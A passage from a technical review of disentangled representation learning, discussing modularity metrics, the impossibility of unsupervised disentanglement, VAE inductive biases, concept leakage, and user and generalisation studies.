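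Mahon, Shah and Lukasiewicz (2023), in *Correcting Flaws in Common Disentanglement Metrics*, identified two other problems. The first is that most scores match each factor with its most informative dimension, so they can match two factors with the same dimension. In their example, images show squares and circles in blue or yellow. Dimension 1 is 0 for blue squares, 1 for yellow circles and random for the rest, so it predicts colour and shape with 75% accuracy each. Dimension 2 is noise. If dimension 2 instead predicts shape with 70% accuracy, the code is closer to having one dimension for each factor, but MIG falls from 0.19 to 0.13.

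Mahon and colleagues add that the average of DCI-D and completeness also falls, but only because completeness does. With mutual information as the measure of importance, DCI-D correctly rises from 0 to 0.24. The example is a good argument against using compactness scores to judge modularity, and against averaging them with modularity scores, but it doesn't show a fault in DCI-D.

The second problem is information that several dimensions hold jointly, as with the XOR code described earlier.

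To deal with both problems, Mahon and colleagues first match every factor with a different dimension, choosing the matches that give the most mutual information in total. They then compute two scores:

- Single-neuron classification measures how accurately the matched dimension alone predicts the factor, adjusted for guessing.
- Neuron knockout trains one neural network to predict the factor from the whole code and another to predict it from everything except the matched dimension. The score is the drop in accuracy.

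In β-VAEs trained on 3D Shapes, the dimension matched to a factor predicted it with about 20% accuracy on average, while a network that used the whole code was 99.8% accurate. Removing the matched dimension lowered accuracy by only 8 percentage points, compared with 60 for PartedVAE, another VAE variant. So the other dimensions in the β-VAEs still contained nearly all the information about each factor.

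This is strong evidence that the codes weren't compact, but weaker evidence that they weren't modular. If a code stores every factor in two identical dimensions, removing one of them loses no information, so neuron knockout gives 0 to a perfectly modular code. Neuron knockout can also give a perfect score to a code that isn't modular. Suppose one dimension stores shape and the other stores the XOR of shape and size. Removing either dimension makes its matched factor unpredictable, so the code gets a perfect score, even though the second dimension depends on both factors. Single-neuron classification does detect this problem, because neither dimension alone predicts size. Mahon and colleagues openly prefer one dimension per factor, and their scores suit that aim better than modularity.

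### What to report

Even a repaired modularity score has to be read alongside other scores. Carbonneau and colleagues recommend scoring modularity, compactness and explicitness separately, and the β-VAE is an example of why this is useful. Vu, Wan and Wei (2026), in *Mutual Information Collapse Explains Disentanglement Failure in β-VAEs*, analysed a simplified linear version and proved that repeatedly applying its training equations with β above 1 drives the information in the code to zero. MIG and SAP also go to zero, so a low value may mean that several dimensions share a factor or that the code is empty. The Modularity Score can mislead in the other direction, since it could stay at 0.90 while the information disappears. Adding an explicitness score to any of these metrics would let readers tell whether the code is empty.

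Carbonneau and colleagues also recommend reporting results for each factor, since an average can't distinguish a code with one badly mixed factor from a code that is slightly mixed everywhere. In *On Disentangled Representations Learned From Correlated Data* (2020), encoders learned from images in which two factors were correlated. The usual scores showed no clear trend as the correlation got stronger, but DCI computed for those two factors alone showed that the codes still mixed them. The other scores showed weak trends or none, even when computed for only those two factors. For modularity, it is probably most useful to publish the full table of dimensions and factors, so readers can see which dimensions mix which factors and how much information each dimension carries.

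A report also needs a baseline. Joshi and colleagues advise running every score on a random code with the same numbers of dimensions, factors and samples. A DCI-D of 0.45 is unimpressive if a random code scores 0.35 with the same predictor. When a code has many more dimensions than factors, they also suggest comparing it with one that has as many dimensions as factors. It would also help to test a deliberately mixed code of the same size, because the rise from 0.42 to 0.80 happened with mixtures and a random code wouldn't reveal it.

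The sample should be much larger than the number of dimensions. In tests with only five factors, Joshi and colleagues found that DCI-D needed at least 500 samples to stabilize and varied widely below 200. Larger codes will need more. Even with enough samples, the score varies somewhat with the choice of images and the training of the predictor, so Carbonneau and colleagues recommend scoring the same code several times and reporting the average and standard deviation.

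## What makes a learned code modular?

Modularity scores compare a code with recorded factor values, but most encoders train only on images. It can be impossible to tell a modular code from a thoroughly mixed one using those images alone.

### The rotation problem

Suppose two factors, v₁ and v₂, are independent and each follows a standard normal distribution. One code copies them. Another rotates them by 45°:

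z₁ = (v₁ + v₂)/√2 and z₂ = (v₂ − v₁)/√2.

Two normal variables with correlation ρ share −½ log₂(1 − ρ²) bits of mutual information, a formula that Vu and colleagues also use. Here ρ² is ½ for every pairing of a dimension with a factor, so each dimension carries half a bit of information about each of v₁ and v₂. With these two factors, the rotated code's Modularity Score is 0.

The distribution of code values doesn't reveal the mixing. The joint distribution of two independent standard normals stays the same under any rotation, so z₁ and z₂ are independent standard normals too. A VAE's penalty pushes codes towards this distribution, and the original and rotated codes fit it equally well. The rotated code is also just as explicit, since v₁ = (z₁ − z₂)/√2 and v₂ = (z₁ + z₂)/√2.

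Smaller rotations barely lower the Modularity Score. At 30°, a quarter of each dimension's variance comes from the wrong factor, but the score is still 0.96 because each dimension has 1 bit of information about its main factor and only 0.21 bits about the other.

Normal distributions are a special case, because most other distributions change shape when rotated. If both factors are uniform, their values fill a square, and a 45° rotation turns it into a diamond, whose two coordinates are no longer independent. Linear independent component analysis uses this change to recover non-normal sources from their weighted sums. But the encoders in this literature are non-linear, and a non-linear mixture can combine the factors while leaving the distribution's shape unchanged.

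### Why images alone can't settle it

Locatello and colleagues proved this for any number of independent factors above one, provided that the factors are continuous. Their proof builds a mixed version of the factors in four steps:

1. Replace each factor value with its percentile. This gives independent uniform variables.
2. Replace each percentile with the standard normal value at that percentile.
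3. Rotate these normal values so that every new one depends on every old one. They remain independent standard normals.
4. Undo step 2 and then step 1.

For example, if two uniform factors have the values 0.9 and 0.5, the matching normal values are 1.28 and 0. The 45° rotation above turns these into 0.91 and −0.91, which convert back to 0.82 and 0.18. Each new value depends on both factors, but over the whole data set the new variables still fill the square evenly. The procedure is reversible, so it loses no information.

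Suppose one program draws images from the original factors, and another starts from the mixed factors and undoes the mixing before drawing. Both produce the same images equally often, so nobody can tell from the images, however many there are, which program made them. Yet a code that is modular for one list of factors is completely mixed for the other.

Discrete factors have the same problem. With two independent fair bits, replacing the second with their XOR leaves all four combinations equally likely.

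The theorem rules out a method that works for every possible generative process, but it leaves open learning modular codes from real images. Locatello and colleagues conclude that a method needs inductive biases (built-in preferences for some solutions over others) that suit the data. Nobody would list percentile-scrambled positions as factors, but that reflects a preference people already have, and an encoder needs some substitute for it.

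### A study of 14,000 models

Locatello and colleagues then tested whether the preferences built into existing methods were good enough. They trained six kinds of VAE on eight image sets, with six penalty strengths for each method and 50 random seeds for each setting. A seed determines the chance elements of training, such as the initial weights. All 14,400 models had ten code dimensions and the same network architecture.

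Besides the β-VAE, they used AnnealedVAE, which loosens the limit on information during training, and FactorVAE and β-TCVAE, which penalise only the dependence between code dimensions. The last two, DIP-VAE-I and DIP-VAE-II, push the covariances between dimensions towards zero.

In the β-VAE and β-TCVAE, a stronger penalty made the noisy codes used in training less correlated, but it increased correlation among the means, which researchers usually take as the code. DIP-VAE-I kept the means uncorrelated because it penalises their covariance directly, but it did no better than the others on most scores and did worse on IRS.

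On average, the choice of method explained 37% of the variation in scores, and method and penalty strength together explained 59%. The random seed accounted for the other 41%, so a lucky run with a poor setting often beat an unlucky run with a good one. In the detailed results, the seed's share averages about 26% for DCI-D and 46% for the Modularity Score. Some of this difference may be noise in the Modularity Score, which gives dead dimensions full weight.

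This would matter less if there were a way to recognise the good runs without labels. Locatello and colleagues tried reconstruction error, the KL penalty and two other quantities that need no labels, and none was a reliable guide. They also tried choosing a setting by its score in one place and using it elsewhere with a new seed. The table gives the percentage of trials in which the chosen setting did at least as well as a random one:

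| | Same image set | Different image set |
|---|---|---|
| Same score | 81.9% | 59.6% |
| Different score | 62.1% | 52.7% |

Someone with unlabelled photographs is in the right-hand column, where the choice is only slightly better than a guess.

#### How far the scores agreed

Most scores ranked the models similarly on dSprites and two of its variants. The Modularity Score was the clear exception, and IRS was a partial one. The scores agreed less on the other image sets.

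DCI-D agreed especially well with MIG, even though MIG measures compactness. One reason is that the trained VAEs seldom spread one factor over several dimensions that encoded nothing else, which would be modular but not compact. They tended either to match factors and dimensions one to one or to mix everything, so modularity and compactness were high or low together. When Locatello and colleagues computed all the scores from the same table of dimensions and factors, MIG agreed more with SAP and completeness and less with DCI-D.

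MIG and DCI-D could still rank individual models in opposite orders. Two models trained on 3D Shapes looked about equally disentangled when the researchers varied one dimension at a time, but one had a MIG of 0.66 and a DCI-D of 0.77, while the other had a MIG of 0.33 and a DCI-D of 0.94. Of the scores they tested, Locatello and colleagues recommend DCI's formula, ideally computed both from tree importances and from mutual information.

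#### Learning from fewer labels

Researchers hoped that disentangled codes would reduce the number of labelled examples needed for later tasks. Locatello and colleagues trained logistic regressions and boosted decision trees to predict the factors from each code, using between 10 and 10,000 labelled images. They measured efficiency as accuracy with 100 labels divided by accuracy with 10,000.

Codes with higher disentanglement scores were not reliably more efficient. The main exception was 3D Shapes, where trees learned faster from codes with a high DCI-D or MIG. Most scores correlated with higher accuracy on the dSprites variants, but that may be because some of the scores partly measure how much information a code contains.

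The rotation example may explain why logistic regression gained nothing. Logistic regression uses weighted sums of all the dimensions, so with its usual penalty it does equally well on a rotated code. A tree splits on one dimension at a time and needs many splits to follow a diagonal boundary, which is consistent with the exception. The result is still weak evidence against modular codes, because few of these models were well disentangled and the efficiency ratio is also close to 1 when a code is so poor that extra labels don't help.

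### How a VAE picks its axes

Some VAEs learn nearly modular codes, so something in them must favor some rotations of the code over others. Rolínek, Zietlow and Martius (2018), in *Variational Autoencoders Pursue PCA Directions (by Accident)*, traced this to the noise that the encoder adds. They proved that a VAE's objective is the same for every rotation of the code, as long as the noise can rotate too. In practice, programmers give each dimension independent noise, probably because that is easier to compute. The noise can then be wider along one axis than another, but it can't be stretched along a diagonal.

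Noise in a code dimension does more damage if the decoded image is sensitive to that dimension. For small noise, the expected damage is about

Σⱼ σⱼ² ‖Jⱼ‖²,

where σⱼ² is the variance of the noise in dimension j and ‖Jⱼ‖ is how much the image changes per unit of change in that dimension. The KL penalty depends on the sum of the logarithms of the variances. For a fixed penalty, their product is therefore fixed, and training has to distribute the noise so that it does the least damage.

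Suppose the image is three times as sensitive to one direction of the code as to another, and the two directions alter the image in unrelated (perpendicular) ways. If the code's axes lie along these directions, the values of ‖Jⱼ‖² are 9 and 1. The best choice is to put less noise in the first dimension than in the second, with variances s/3 and 3s for some small number s. The error from noise is then 9 × s/3 + 1 × 3s = 6s. After a 45° rotation, both values of ‖Jⱼ‖² are 5, the best variances are s and s, and the error is 10s. The rotated code has the same penalty but two-thirds more error from noise.

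Training therefore favours codes whose dimensions change the image in perpendicular ways, much like the directions found by principal component analysis (PCA). This separates the generative factors only if they happen to change the pixels in perpendicular ways too. If the image were equally sensitive to two directions in the code, the noise would do the same damage however those directions were rotated, and training would not favour any rotation. Rolínek and colleagues call the alignment accidental because nobody chose the independent noise for that purpose.

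### Why a large β destroys information

The penalty may help to align the code, but too heavy a penalty can destroy it, as the linear model analysed by Vu and colleagues shows. In this model, the encoder multiplies the observation by a gain, b, and adds noise with variance s. Their equations refit the decoder to the encoder and then the encoder to the decoder. With a single dimension, each round divides b/s by the penalty weight, β. At β = 2, ten rounds divide it by 1,024. Because s never exceeds 1, b goes to zero and the code becomes pure noise.

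A decoder that receives no code can at best reproduce the overall distribution of images. Compared with that baseline, each bit in the code improves the reconstruction term by at most one bit but adds at least β bits to the penalty, so an empty code is the best solution for any β above 1. This holds whether the information is separated or mixed.

β-VAEs trained on images still encode some factors with β = 4, or even 150. A likely reason is that their decoders predict each pixel separately, so they can't reproduce the distribution of images without a code. One bit about a shape's position can then improve the prediction of hundreds of pixels, enough to outweigh the penalty for encoding it. Encoding a factor that affects only a few pixels may not improve the prediction enough, which fits the order in which details disappear as capacity falls. The linear model's threshold of 1 should therefore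 not be applied to image encoders.

Vu and colleagues checked the linear result with 100-dimensional data generated from five factors. The information measures collapsed once β passed 1, whether they solved the equations directly or used ordinary gradient training. Their remedy adds λ times the squared reconstruction error to the loss, which counteracts the shrinking gain. They report that it also preserved information over a wider range of β on dSprites, 3D Shapes and images of a robot arm. MIG and SAP, which are central to their analysis, measure compactness, so the results are stronger evidence that the remedy preserves information than that it separates factors.

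### Pairs, possible combinations and fixed values

Other methods give the encoder information or a constraint that distinguishes a code from its rotation. One option is to train on pairs of images that differ in only one factor. Roth and colleagues cite several proofs that paired data or other side information can make disentanglement possible. In the rotation example, raising v₁ by 1 changes one dimension of the copying code but both dimensions of the rotated code, each by about 0.71. A rule that only one dimension may change would therefore exclude the rotation. Applying this rule requires knowing that only one factor changed, but not which one. Ridgeway and Mozer's F-statistic loss relies on similar information.

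Roth and colleagues' own method needs no pairs. It pushes every pair of code dimensions towards factorised support, so that all combinations of their values can occur. For two uniform factors between −1 and 1, the aligned code fills a square, while the rotated code fills a diamond and leaves the corners of its bounding square empty. The training penalty is a Hausdorff distance, here the largest distance from any point in the bounding square to its nearest code. It is 0 for the square and 1 for the diamond.

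Across more than 20,000 models, the method improved DCI-D by up to 61% relative to existing methods. But the impossibility theorem still applies, because the four-step construction maps the square onto itself. Roth and colleagues acknowledge that they still rely on the biases built into autoencoders.

Hsu and colleagues, who proposed InfoM, instead use latent quantisation, which restricts each code dimension to a few learned values, and strong weight decay, which keeps the network's weights small. If two factors have three values each, a code that copies them needs three values per dimension, while a code that stores their sum and difference needs five. The restriction alone isn't enough, because an encoder could still assign the nine combinations of factor values to the nine available codes in a scrambled order. The weight decay is meant to discourage such complicated assignments.

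### Non-negative activity at low energy

Biological neurons can't fire at a negative rate, and firing costs energy. Whittington, Dorrell and colleagues (2022), in *Disentanglement with Biological Constraints*, proved that these two facts can be enough to produce modular codes in a simple linear setting. Their first theorem has the following assumptions:

- The factors are independent, with mean 0, the same variance and the same range, from −a to a.
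- Each neuron computes a weighted sum of the factors plus a constant, called its bias.
- No neuron's activity is ever negative.
- The variances of the neurons add up to a fixed amount, so the network can't save energy by switching everything off.

Among all such codes, those with the lowest average squared activity have at most one factor per neuron.

A neuron that copies one factor needs a bias of a to stay non-negative. A neuron that computes 0.8e₁ − 0.6e₂, where e₁ and e₂ are the factors, has the same variance but can fall to −1.4a, so it needs a bias of 1.4a. The larger bias raises the neuron's average squared activity, which is the variance plus the square of the mean. For uniform factors with a = 1, this is 0.33 + 1 = 1.33 for the copy and 0.33 + 1.96 = 2.29 for the mixture.

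This argument needs independence only to guarantee that both factors can reach their extremes together. Suppose that |e₁| + |e₂| never exceeds a, so that the possible combinations form a diamond. Two neurons that compute the rotated sum and difference then need biases of only a/√2 each, while two neurons that each copy one factor still need biases of a, which now favors the mixed code. Dorrell and colleagues later argued that range, rather than independence, drives modularity under these constraints. This makes the theory similar to the method of Roth and colleagues, which also depends on which combinations can occur and not on how often they do.

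The second theorem covers networks that receive only mixtures of the factors. If the neurons can reconstruct those mixtures exactly through weights of fixed total size, each neuron in the lowest-energy codes again represents at most one factor, and together the neurons represent every factor. The theorem requires that the mixtures preserve the angles between factors and that the neurons respond linearly to the factors. Whittington and colleagues added the linearity condition in a correction, after a reader found an error in the original proof.

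Neither theorem implies compactness. Four copies of a neuron, each at half activity, use the same energy as the original.

In experiments with small linear networks, removing any one of the constraints produced mixed neurons, and replacing the constraints with a sparsity penalty also failed to separate the factors. These tests used a score with the same formula as InfoM, so the results are direct evidence about modularity. In deeper networks with inputs distorted by cubing, only the later layers separated the factors. On 3D Shapes, making a β-VAE's code non-negative raised its MIG, which is evidence about compactness rather than modularity.

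The same constraints may explain some findings about brains. Whittington and colleagues simulated an animal that has to track its place in a room and its position relative to objects. When the objects moved between settings, the simulated neurons divided into two groups. One resembled grid cells, which fire at regularly spaced places, and the other resembled object-vector cells, which fire at a certain distance and direction from an object. When the objects stayed in the same places, the animal's place in the room predicted its position relative to them, and the grid-like patterns warped towards the objects.

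### Complete or Sparse

In *Complete or Sparse*, Zhou and Klindt (2026) extend this reasoning to non-linear networks that learn to classify. They assume that an unknown but reversible function turns the factors into inputs, that the log-odds between any two classes are a weighted sum of the factors, and that training finds the best possible solution.

In their first theorem, the labels depend on some number of independent weighted sums of the factors. If the network's final layer has at least that many neurons, the part of its code that affects classification is a linear function of the factors. Labels therefore rule out the non-linear scrambling in the impossibility theorem, but the code can still be a rotation or other linear mixture of the factors.

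#### One factor per neuron

Zhou and Klindt remove the linear mixing by adding stronger assumptions. They assume that the factors are never negative and that, within each class, they are independent and follow exponential distributions, so small values are common and large ones rare. All classes are equally likely and have the same entropy. There are as many neurons as factors, and the labels depend on every factor. The neurons are non-negative, have a fixed total variance within classes, and use as little energy as possible.

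Under these conditions, each neuron in every optimal solution encodes a positive multiple of a different factor. Such a code is modular, compact and linearly decodable.

The proof again compares energies, meaning average squared activities. In a class where two factors each have mean 1 and variance 1, a neuron that copies one of them has an energy of 1 + 1² = 2. A neuron that computes 0.8 times one plus 0.6 times the other also has variance 1, but its mean is 1.4, so its energy is 1 + 1.96 = 2.96. Negative weights would lower the mean, but they would make the neuron's activity negative for some inputs.

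In simulations with five factors and 100 classes, all the networks recovered the factors up to a linear mixture. Single-factor neurons appeared only when the outputs were non-negative and the factors were exponentially distributed, and they appeared slowly. After a million updates, only three of ten runs without weight decay had a mean correlation coefficient (MCC) of at least 0.90, compared with all ten runs with a weight decay of 0.03.

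In simulations, the theorem's conclusion was robust to violations of some of its assumptions but not others. With weight decay, moderate dependence between the factors had little effect. But when the researchers flipped the signs of 10% of the factor values, MCC fell from 0.99 to 0.77. A linear output layer, which permits negative activity, still reached 0.97. At least in these simulations, non-negative factors and small weights seem to matter more than non-negative neural activity.

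#### Too few neurons

If the final layer has fewer neurons than the number of weighted sums the labels depend on, the best code is generally non-linear. No linear rule can then recover all the factors. Zhou and Klindt tested this with labels that depended on eight such sums. Non-linear encoders predicted the labels better than linear ones when the final layer had fewer than eight neurons, and both were almost perfect with eight or more.

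A code may also have enough neurons for the labels but fewer neurons than factors. Some neurons then have to mix factors, but the factors may still be recoverable if only a few are active at once. Suppose three factors share two neurons. The first activates only neuron 1, the second only neuron 2, and the third both equally. If at most one factor is active at a time, the pattern of activity shows which one it is. But if two can be active together, the first and second at equal strength produce the same pattern as the third.

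Zhou and Klindt prove that the learned code keeps enough information for this kind of recovery if different sparse combinations of factors always affect the labels differently. Language model researchers call such overlapping storage "superposition". In the example, neuron 1 responds to two factors, so the code isn't modular, even though another network could turn it into a modular one.

In a test with 16 factors and eight neurons, a decoder that was given the mapping from factors to neurons recovered the factors well. An ordinary linear decoder explained only about half the variation. A method that had to learn the mapping reached an MCC of about 0.86 when one factor was active at a time, and did markedly worse with two or three.

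## Do modular codes help people understand a model, or help the model perform?

Researchers have hoped that modular codes would be easier for people to read, and that systems built on them would learn faster or cope better with unfamiliar inputs. These two claims need separate evidence because a neural network with enough training data can untangle a mixed code that a person looking at one number at a time usually can't.

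### A test with sliders

Ross, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating the Interpretability of Generative Models by Interactive Reconstruction*, measured how well people understood a code by asking them to use it. Each participant saw two pictures and a slider for every code dimension, and had to make the first picture match the second. Moving a slider changed its dimension's value, and a decoder immediately redrew the first picture. Someone who knows what each slider does should be able to move it straight to the right place.

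The study used two data sets: dSprites and Sinelines, a set of curves that each combine a straight line with a wave. For each data set, it compared three five-dimensional codes: one from an ordinary autoencoder, one from a VAE, and one listing the true factor values. Fifteen people recruited online for each data set tried all three codes in random order, with five pictures per code. They could skip a picture after trying for 30 seconds.

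| Data set | Code | DCI-D | MIG | Pictures matched | Difficulty (1 to 7) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| dSprites | Autoencoder | 0.14 | 0.03 | 15% | 6.9 |
| dSprites | VAE | 0.40 | 0.09 | 51% | 6.2 |
| dSprites | True factors | 1.00 | 1.00 | 75% | 4.2 |
| Sinelines | Autoencoder | 0.21 | 0.03 | 34% | 5.9 |
| Sinelines | VAE | 0.40 | 0.15 | 63% | 4.1 |
| Sinelines | True factors | 1.00 | 1.00 | 83% | 4.0 |

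People matched far more pictures with the true factors than with the autoencoder's code, and the difference is much too large to be due to chance. The VAE scored between the two, but that ranking is less certain. Even with the true factors, which form a perfectly modular code, people failed on a quarter of the dSprites pictures.

The two VAE codes have the same DCI-D, but people found the one for dSprites much harder. Ross and colleagues also asked a few students to think aloud while they worked, and the students' comments suggest why. In the dSprites code, two sliders moved the shape diagonally, much like the sum-and-difference code in the running example. The student who used it found this confusing and resorted to trial and error. In the Sinelines code, the slope and height of the line each had their own slider. So two codes with the same modularity score can differ greatly in usability,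 depending on which factors they mix.

Ross and colleagues then used handwritten digits, which have no recorded list of factors. Another 105 people took part, 15 for each model. With five code dimensions, they matched 38% of the pictures using the autoencoder, 40% using the VAE, 51% using InfoGAN and 62% using a β-TCVAE. The best result, 73%, came from a β-TCVAE that had also learned from digit labels, so that a row of buttons selected the digit and the sliders changed its style. With ten dimensions, people matched 35% using the autoencoder and 71% using the model with labels. The true gap is probably wider, because the study left out people who matched no pictures. It kept only 42% of those who tried the ten-dimensional autoencoder, compared with 88% for the model with labels.

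This is good evidence that people find disentangled codes easier to use, but it doesn't isolate modularity. DCI-D and MIG rise together from the autoencoder to the true factors, so compactness could explain the results equally well. A code that stores an angle as a sine and a cosine is modular, yet people would have to move its two sliders together. Nobody in the study tried such a code. In the digit experiment, the winning model also had the advantage of labels and buttons. The task measures how well people can control a decoder, which may differ from how well they can read the code of a given picture.

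A simpler test gave misleading results. Participants saw a picture and examples of how one code dimension affected other pictures, then guessed whether that dimension was low, medium or high. In one version of the test on Sinelines, they were right 81% of the time with the autoencoder and 65% with the true factors, though this difference wasn't significant after correcting for multiple comparisons. The students who thought aloud said they had matched similar-looking pictures without trying to work out what the dimension meant. The true factors also included the wave's phase, whose lowest and highest values look almost identical because they are a full turn apart.

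Two later user studies tested explanations of a model's output, which is a different question. *InfoDisent* (2024) reports that people who saw its explanations of an image classifier understood the classifier's decisions significantly better than random guessing, with 60 participants per data set. Beating random guessing is a weak test, and it gives little evidence about whether a mixed code would have done worse. *Conceptualizing Embeddings* (2026) asked 23 participants which of two lists of five concepts they preferred as an explanation of an image, but people can prefer an explanation without understanding the model any better.

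*Are Representation Disentanglement and Interpretability Linked in Recommendation Models?* (2025) compared five recommendation models on four data sets and found that more disentangled codes scored higher on interpretability. It measured interpretability with feature attribution, which estimates how much each input contributed to a result. The paper compared two automatic scores and did not test people, so Ross and colleagues' study remains the more direct test of whether such codes help people understand a model.

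### How a labelled unit leaks

Another way to make a code readable is to choose in advance which concept each unit will represent. A concept bottleneck model predicts a list of human-chosen concepts, such as "yellow" and "long beak" for a bird, and then predicts the species from those values alone. Giving each concept its own unit doesn't guarantee modularity, because a unit can predict its own concept perfectly and still carry information about another one. Researchers call this concept leakage.

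For example, suppose half of the birds are yellow and, independently, half have long beaks. The "yellow" unit outputs 0.95 for yellow birds with long beaks, 0.85 for yellow birds with short beaks and 0.05 for all other birds. Rounding these values always gives the right colour. But among yellow birds, the exact value also shows whether the beak is long or short. The unit has 1 bit of mutual information with colour and ½ bit with beak length, so it isn't modular.

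This matters when someone corrects the model. A person who raises the yellow unit from 0.85 to 0.95 means only that the bird is definitely yellow, but the species predictor may have learned to treat the higher value as a sign of a longer beak.

Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2023) proposed two scores for such impurities in *Towards Robust Metrics for Concept Representation Evaluation*. The oracle impurity score compares two tables, one showing how well each unit predicts each concept and the other showing how well the true concepts predict each other. Both use the area under the ROC curve, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. In the example, the "yellow" unit predicts beak length with an area of 0.875, while the bird's true colour predicts it with only 0.5, and the difference comes from leakage.

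Because of this comparison, the score doesn't penalize a model for correlations between concepts, so it avoids the main problem with the pairwise reading of modularity. If two balanced concepts agree 90% of the time, a perfect copy of one predicts the other with an area of 0.9. The true concept predicts the other equally well, so the excess is zero.

The second score, the niche impurity score, detects information spread over several units. The units most closely related to a concept form its "niche". The score measures how well all the units outside the niche together predict the concept, averaged over concepts and niche sizes. A score of 0.5 means that these units predict no better than chance. This score can detect impurities that the first score misses, such as when beak length can be predicted from two units together but from neither alone, as in the earlier XOR examples.

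*Concepts' Information Bottleneck Models* (2026) still uses both scores, partly because they don't assume that concepts are independent. But later tests have found problems with them:

- In the pairs of models compared in *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* (2025), the niche score appeared to be anticorrelated with leakage, so the models that leaked less looked worse.
- *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Respect Localities?* (2024) describes models that predict a concept using the wrong part of the image. Both scores rated these models as free of impurities, because they compare predictions with true concepts and don't check what the predictions depend on. Altering the images exposed the fault, much as a red banana would expose the yellow-banana detector.

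### Names that people share

Removing leakage from a code still doesn't guarantee that people can understand it. In *Interpretability is in the Mind of the Beholder*, Marconato and colleagues (2023) define disentanglement as modularity, and interpretability as alignment between the model's representation and the user's concepts. *GlanceNets* (2022) had argued that alignment is strictly stronger than disentanglement, because a representation is interpretable only if the model and the user can communicate with it and it has roughly the same meaning for both.

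A modular code can still be hard for a person to understand. A code dimension could copy an object's horizontal position but number the 32 positions in a random order. It would be perfectly modular, yet nobody could tell from two of its values which object was further to the right. A dimension could also copy a factor that the user has no concept for. An electrician could make sense of a dimension that tracks voltage, but someone who had never heard of voltage could not.

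Ross and colleagues saw something like this with the β-TCVAE's digits. Students named one slider "thickness", "0-1", "closedness" and "2-0". One student said of the sliders that "there's not an agreed upon word for it". In the model trained with digit labels, the four names for the buttons were all versions of "digit", "number" or "class".

Marconato and colleagues' argument seems right, and it implies that modularity is at most part of what makes a code readable. It also implies that a modularity score computed against a list of factors is evidence of readability only if readers think in terms of those factors.

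### Solving puzzles with fewer examples

The second claim, that modular codes help later systems, had early support from van Steenkiste, Schmidhuber and colleagues (2019), in *Are Disentangled Representations Helpful for Abstract Visual Reasoning?*. They built puzzles like those in some intelligence tests, each a 3 × 3 grid of images with the last one missing. The solver has to choose the missing image from six candidates. In each row, one to three factors, such as the object's colour, stay constant, and the solver has to work out which.

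They trained 360 encoders of the kinds that Locatello and colleagues studied, on versions of dSprites and 3D Shapes. They then froze each encoder and trained ten puzzle-solving networks on its codes, 3,600 in all. By the end of training, these networks solved on average about 80% of the dSprites puzzles and 90% of the 3D Shapes puzzles, compared with 17% for guessing.

Early in training, the networks did better when their codes were more disentangled. The advantage shrank as training continued, and by 100,000 steps disentanglement no longer correlated strongly with accuracy. By then, accuracy depended more on whether the code held enough detail to reconstruct the images. We would expect this if mixing factors makes a code harder to use at first but doesn't remove any information.

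The "few samples" here were up to 640,000 puzzles, since the early period lasted up to 20,000 steps and each step used 32 new puzzles. The experiment shows faster learning, but not that a modular code lets a system learn from a handful of examples.

The β-VAE and FactorVAE scores best predicted early success, followed by DCI-D, while MIG and SAP were only weakly related to it. Van Steenkiste and colleagues point out that the better predictors mostly measure modularity and the weaker ones compactness. This is encouraging for modularity, but the two best predictors can also give perfect scores to codes with mixed dimensions. Both check whether fixing a factor has a recognisable effect on the code, which may be what a model needs to solve a puzzle about constant factors.

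*Weakly-Supervised Disentanglement Without Compromises* (2020) repeated the puzzle experiment on 3D Shapes with encoders trained on pairs of images that shared some factors. It again found a benefit only when the networks had seen relatively few puzzles. Locatello and colleagues had found no reliable gain in efficiency on the much simpler task of predicting single factors, so the benefit seems to depend on the task.

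### Combinations missing from the training images

If a network has a separate dimension for shape and another for position, it seems that it should be able to handle a familiar shape in an unfamiliar place. Montero, Ludwig and colleagues (2021), in *The Role of Disentanglement in Generalisation*, tested this by removing images from dSprites and 3D Shapes in three ways:

1. They removed one narrow combination of all the factors, such as small ellipses in the bottom right corner at certain angles.
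2. They removed every image that combined certain values of two factors, such as all squares in the right half of the picture. The networks still saw squares on the left and other shapes on the right.
3. They removed some values of a factor completely, such as every position in the right half.

VAEs, β-VAEs and FactorVAEs with a wide range of DCI-D scores were tested on reconstructing images left out of training. All of them handled the first test and failed the other two, however disentangled their codes were, but they failed in different ways. Given a square on the right, the entangled models tended to draw a blob in the correct place, while the more disentangled ones drew the most similar shape they had seen there.

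The third test is arguably unfair, since a network can't recombine a value it has never seen. The second test is the important one because it removes only a sixth of the dSprites images, and the network has seen each part of the missing combination.

Montero and colleagues considered whether reconstruction was too easy a task to make the networks use their codes properly. They therefore trained a model to take two images and an instruction, and to change one factor of the first image to match the second. This produced fairly modular codes, but the pattern of results stayed the same. The reconstruction errors below are negative log-likelihoods, for which lower is better:

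| What they removed | DCI-D | Error on training images | Error on missing images |
|---|---|---|---|
| One narrow combination | 0.96 | 37 | 14 |
| A range of combinations | 0.71 | 50 | 346 |
| Some values of a factor | 0.82 | 32 | 19,139 |

A follow-up, *Lost in Latent Space* (Montero, Bowers and colleagues, 2022), looked at the codes themselves. The models had very high disentanglement scores on the training images, typically above 0.95. But when the encoders received a combination missing from the training images, they put it in the wrong place, often on top of the codes for combinations they had seen. The encoders usually got the position or colour right but the shape wrong.

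The codes were therefore modular only for the combinations in the training data. If a square's code turns into that of an ellipse when the square moves to the right, the shape dimension depends on position. Under the interventional reading, this would have been a failure of modularity, but a score computed on the training images can't detect it. So modular codes appear to generalise poorly partly because they stop being modular on new combinations.

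That can't be the whole explanation. In the first study, Montero and colleagues also gave the decoder the true factor values, with no encoder. This code is modular for every combination, but the decoder still couldn't draw the missing combinations.

### Correlated factors

*On Disentangled Representations Learned From Correlated Data* seems at first to contradict these results. It covers 4,260 models, most trained on images in which two factors tended to vary together, such as object size and viewing angle in 3D Shapes. With the strongest correlation, a score for how much the codes mixed these two factors averaged 0.38, compared with 0.09 for a typical uncorrelated pair.

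The paper proves that a VAE has to mix correlated factors in its code if it matches the training data exactly. Suppose foot length and body height are correlated. A VAE samples its code dimensions independently, so if each factor had its own dimension, the decoder would generate many tall people with very small feet, who are rare in the training data.

Yet one of these mixed codes generalised well. The model with the highest DCI-D among the 180 trained on the most strongly correlated images could reconstruct large objects at angles where it had only seen small ones. Its codes for these images extended the grid formed by the training codes, although the grid was tilted relative to the axes. This evidence is mostly visual and centres on one model, so we can't tell from it how often this happens. The model may have generalised because size and angle change gradually, which lets a network continue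 a trend, whereas no trend leads from an ellipse to a square.

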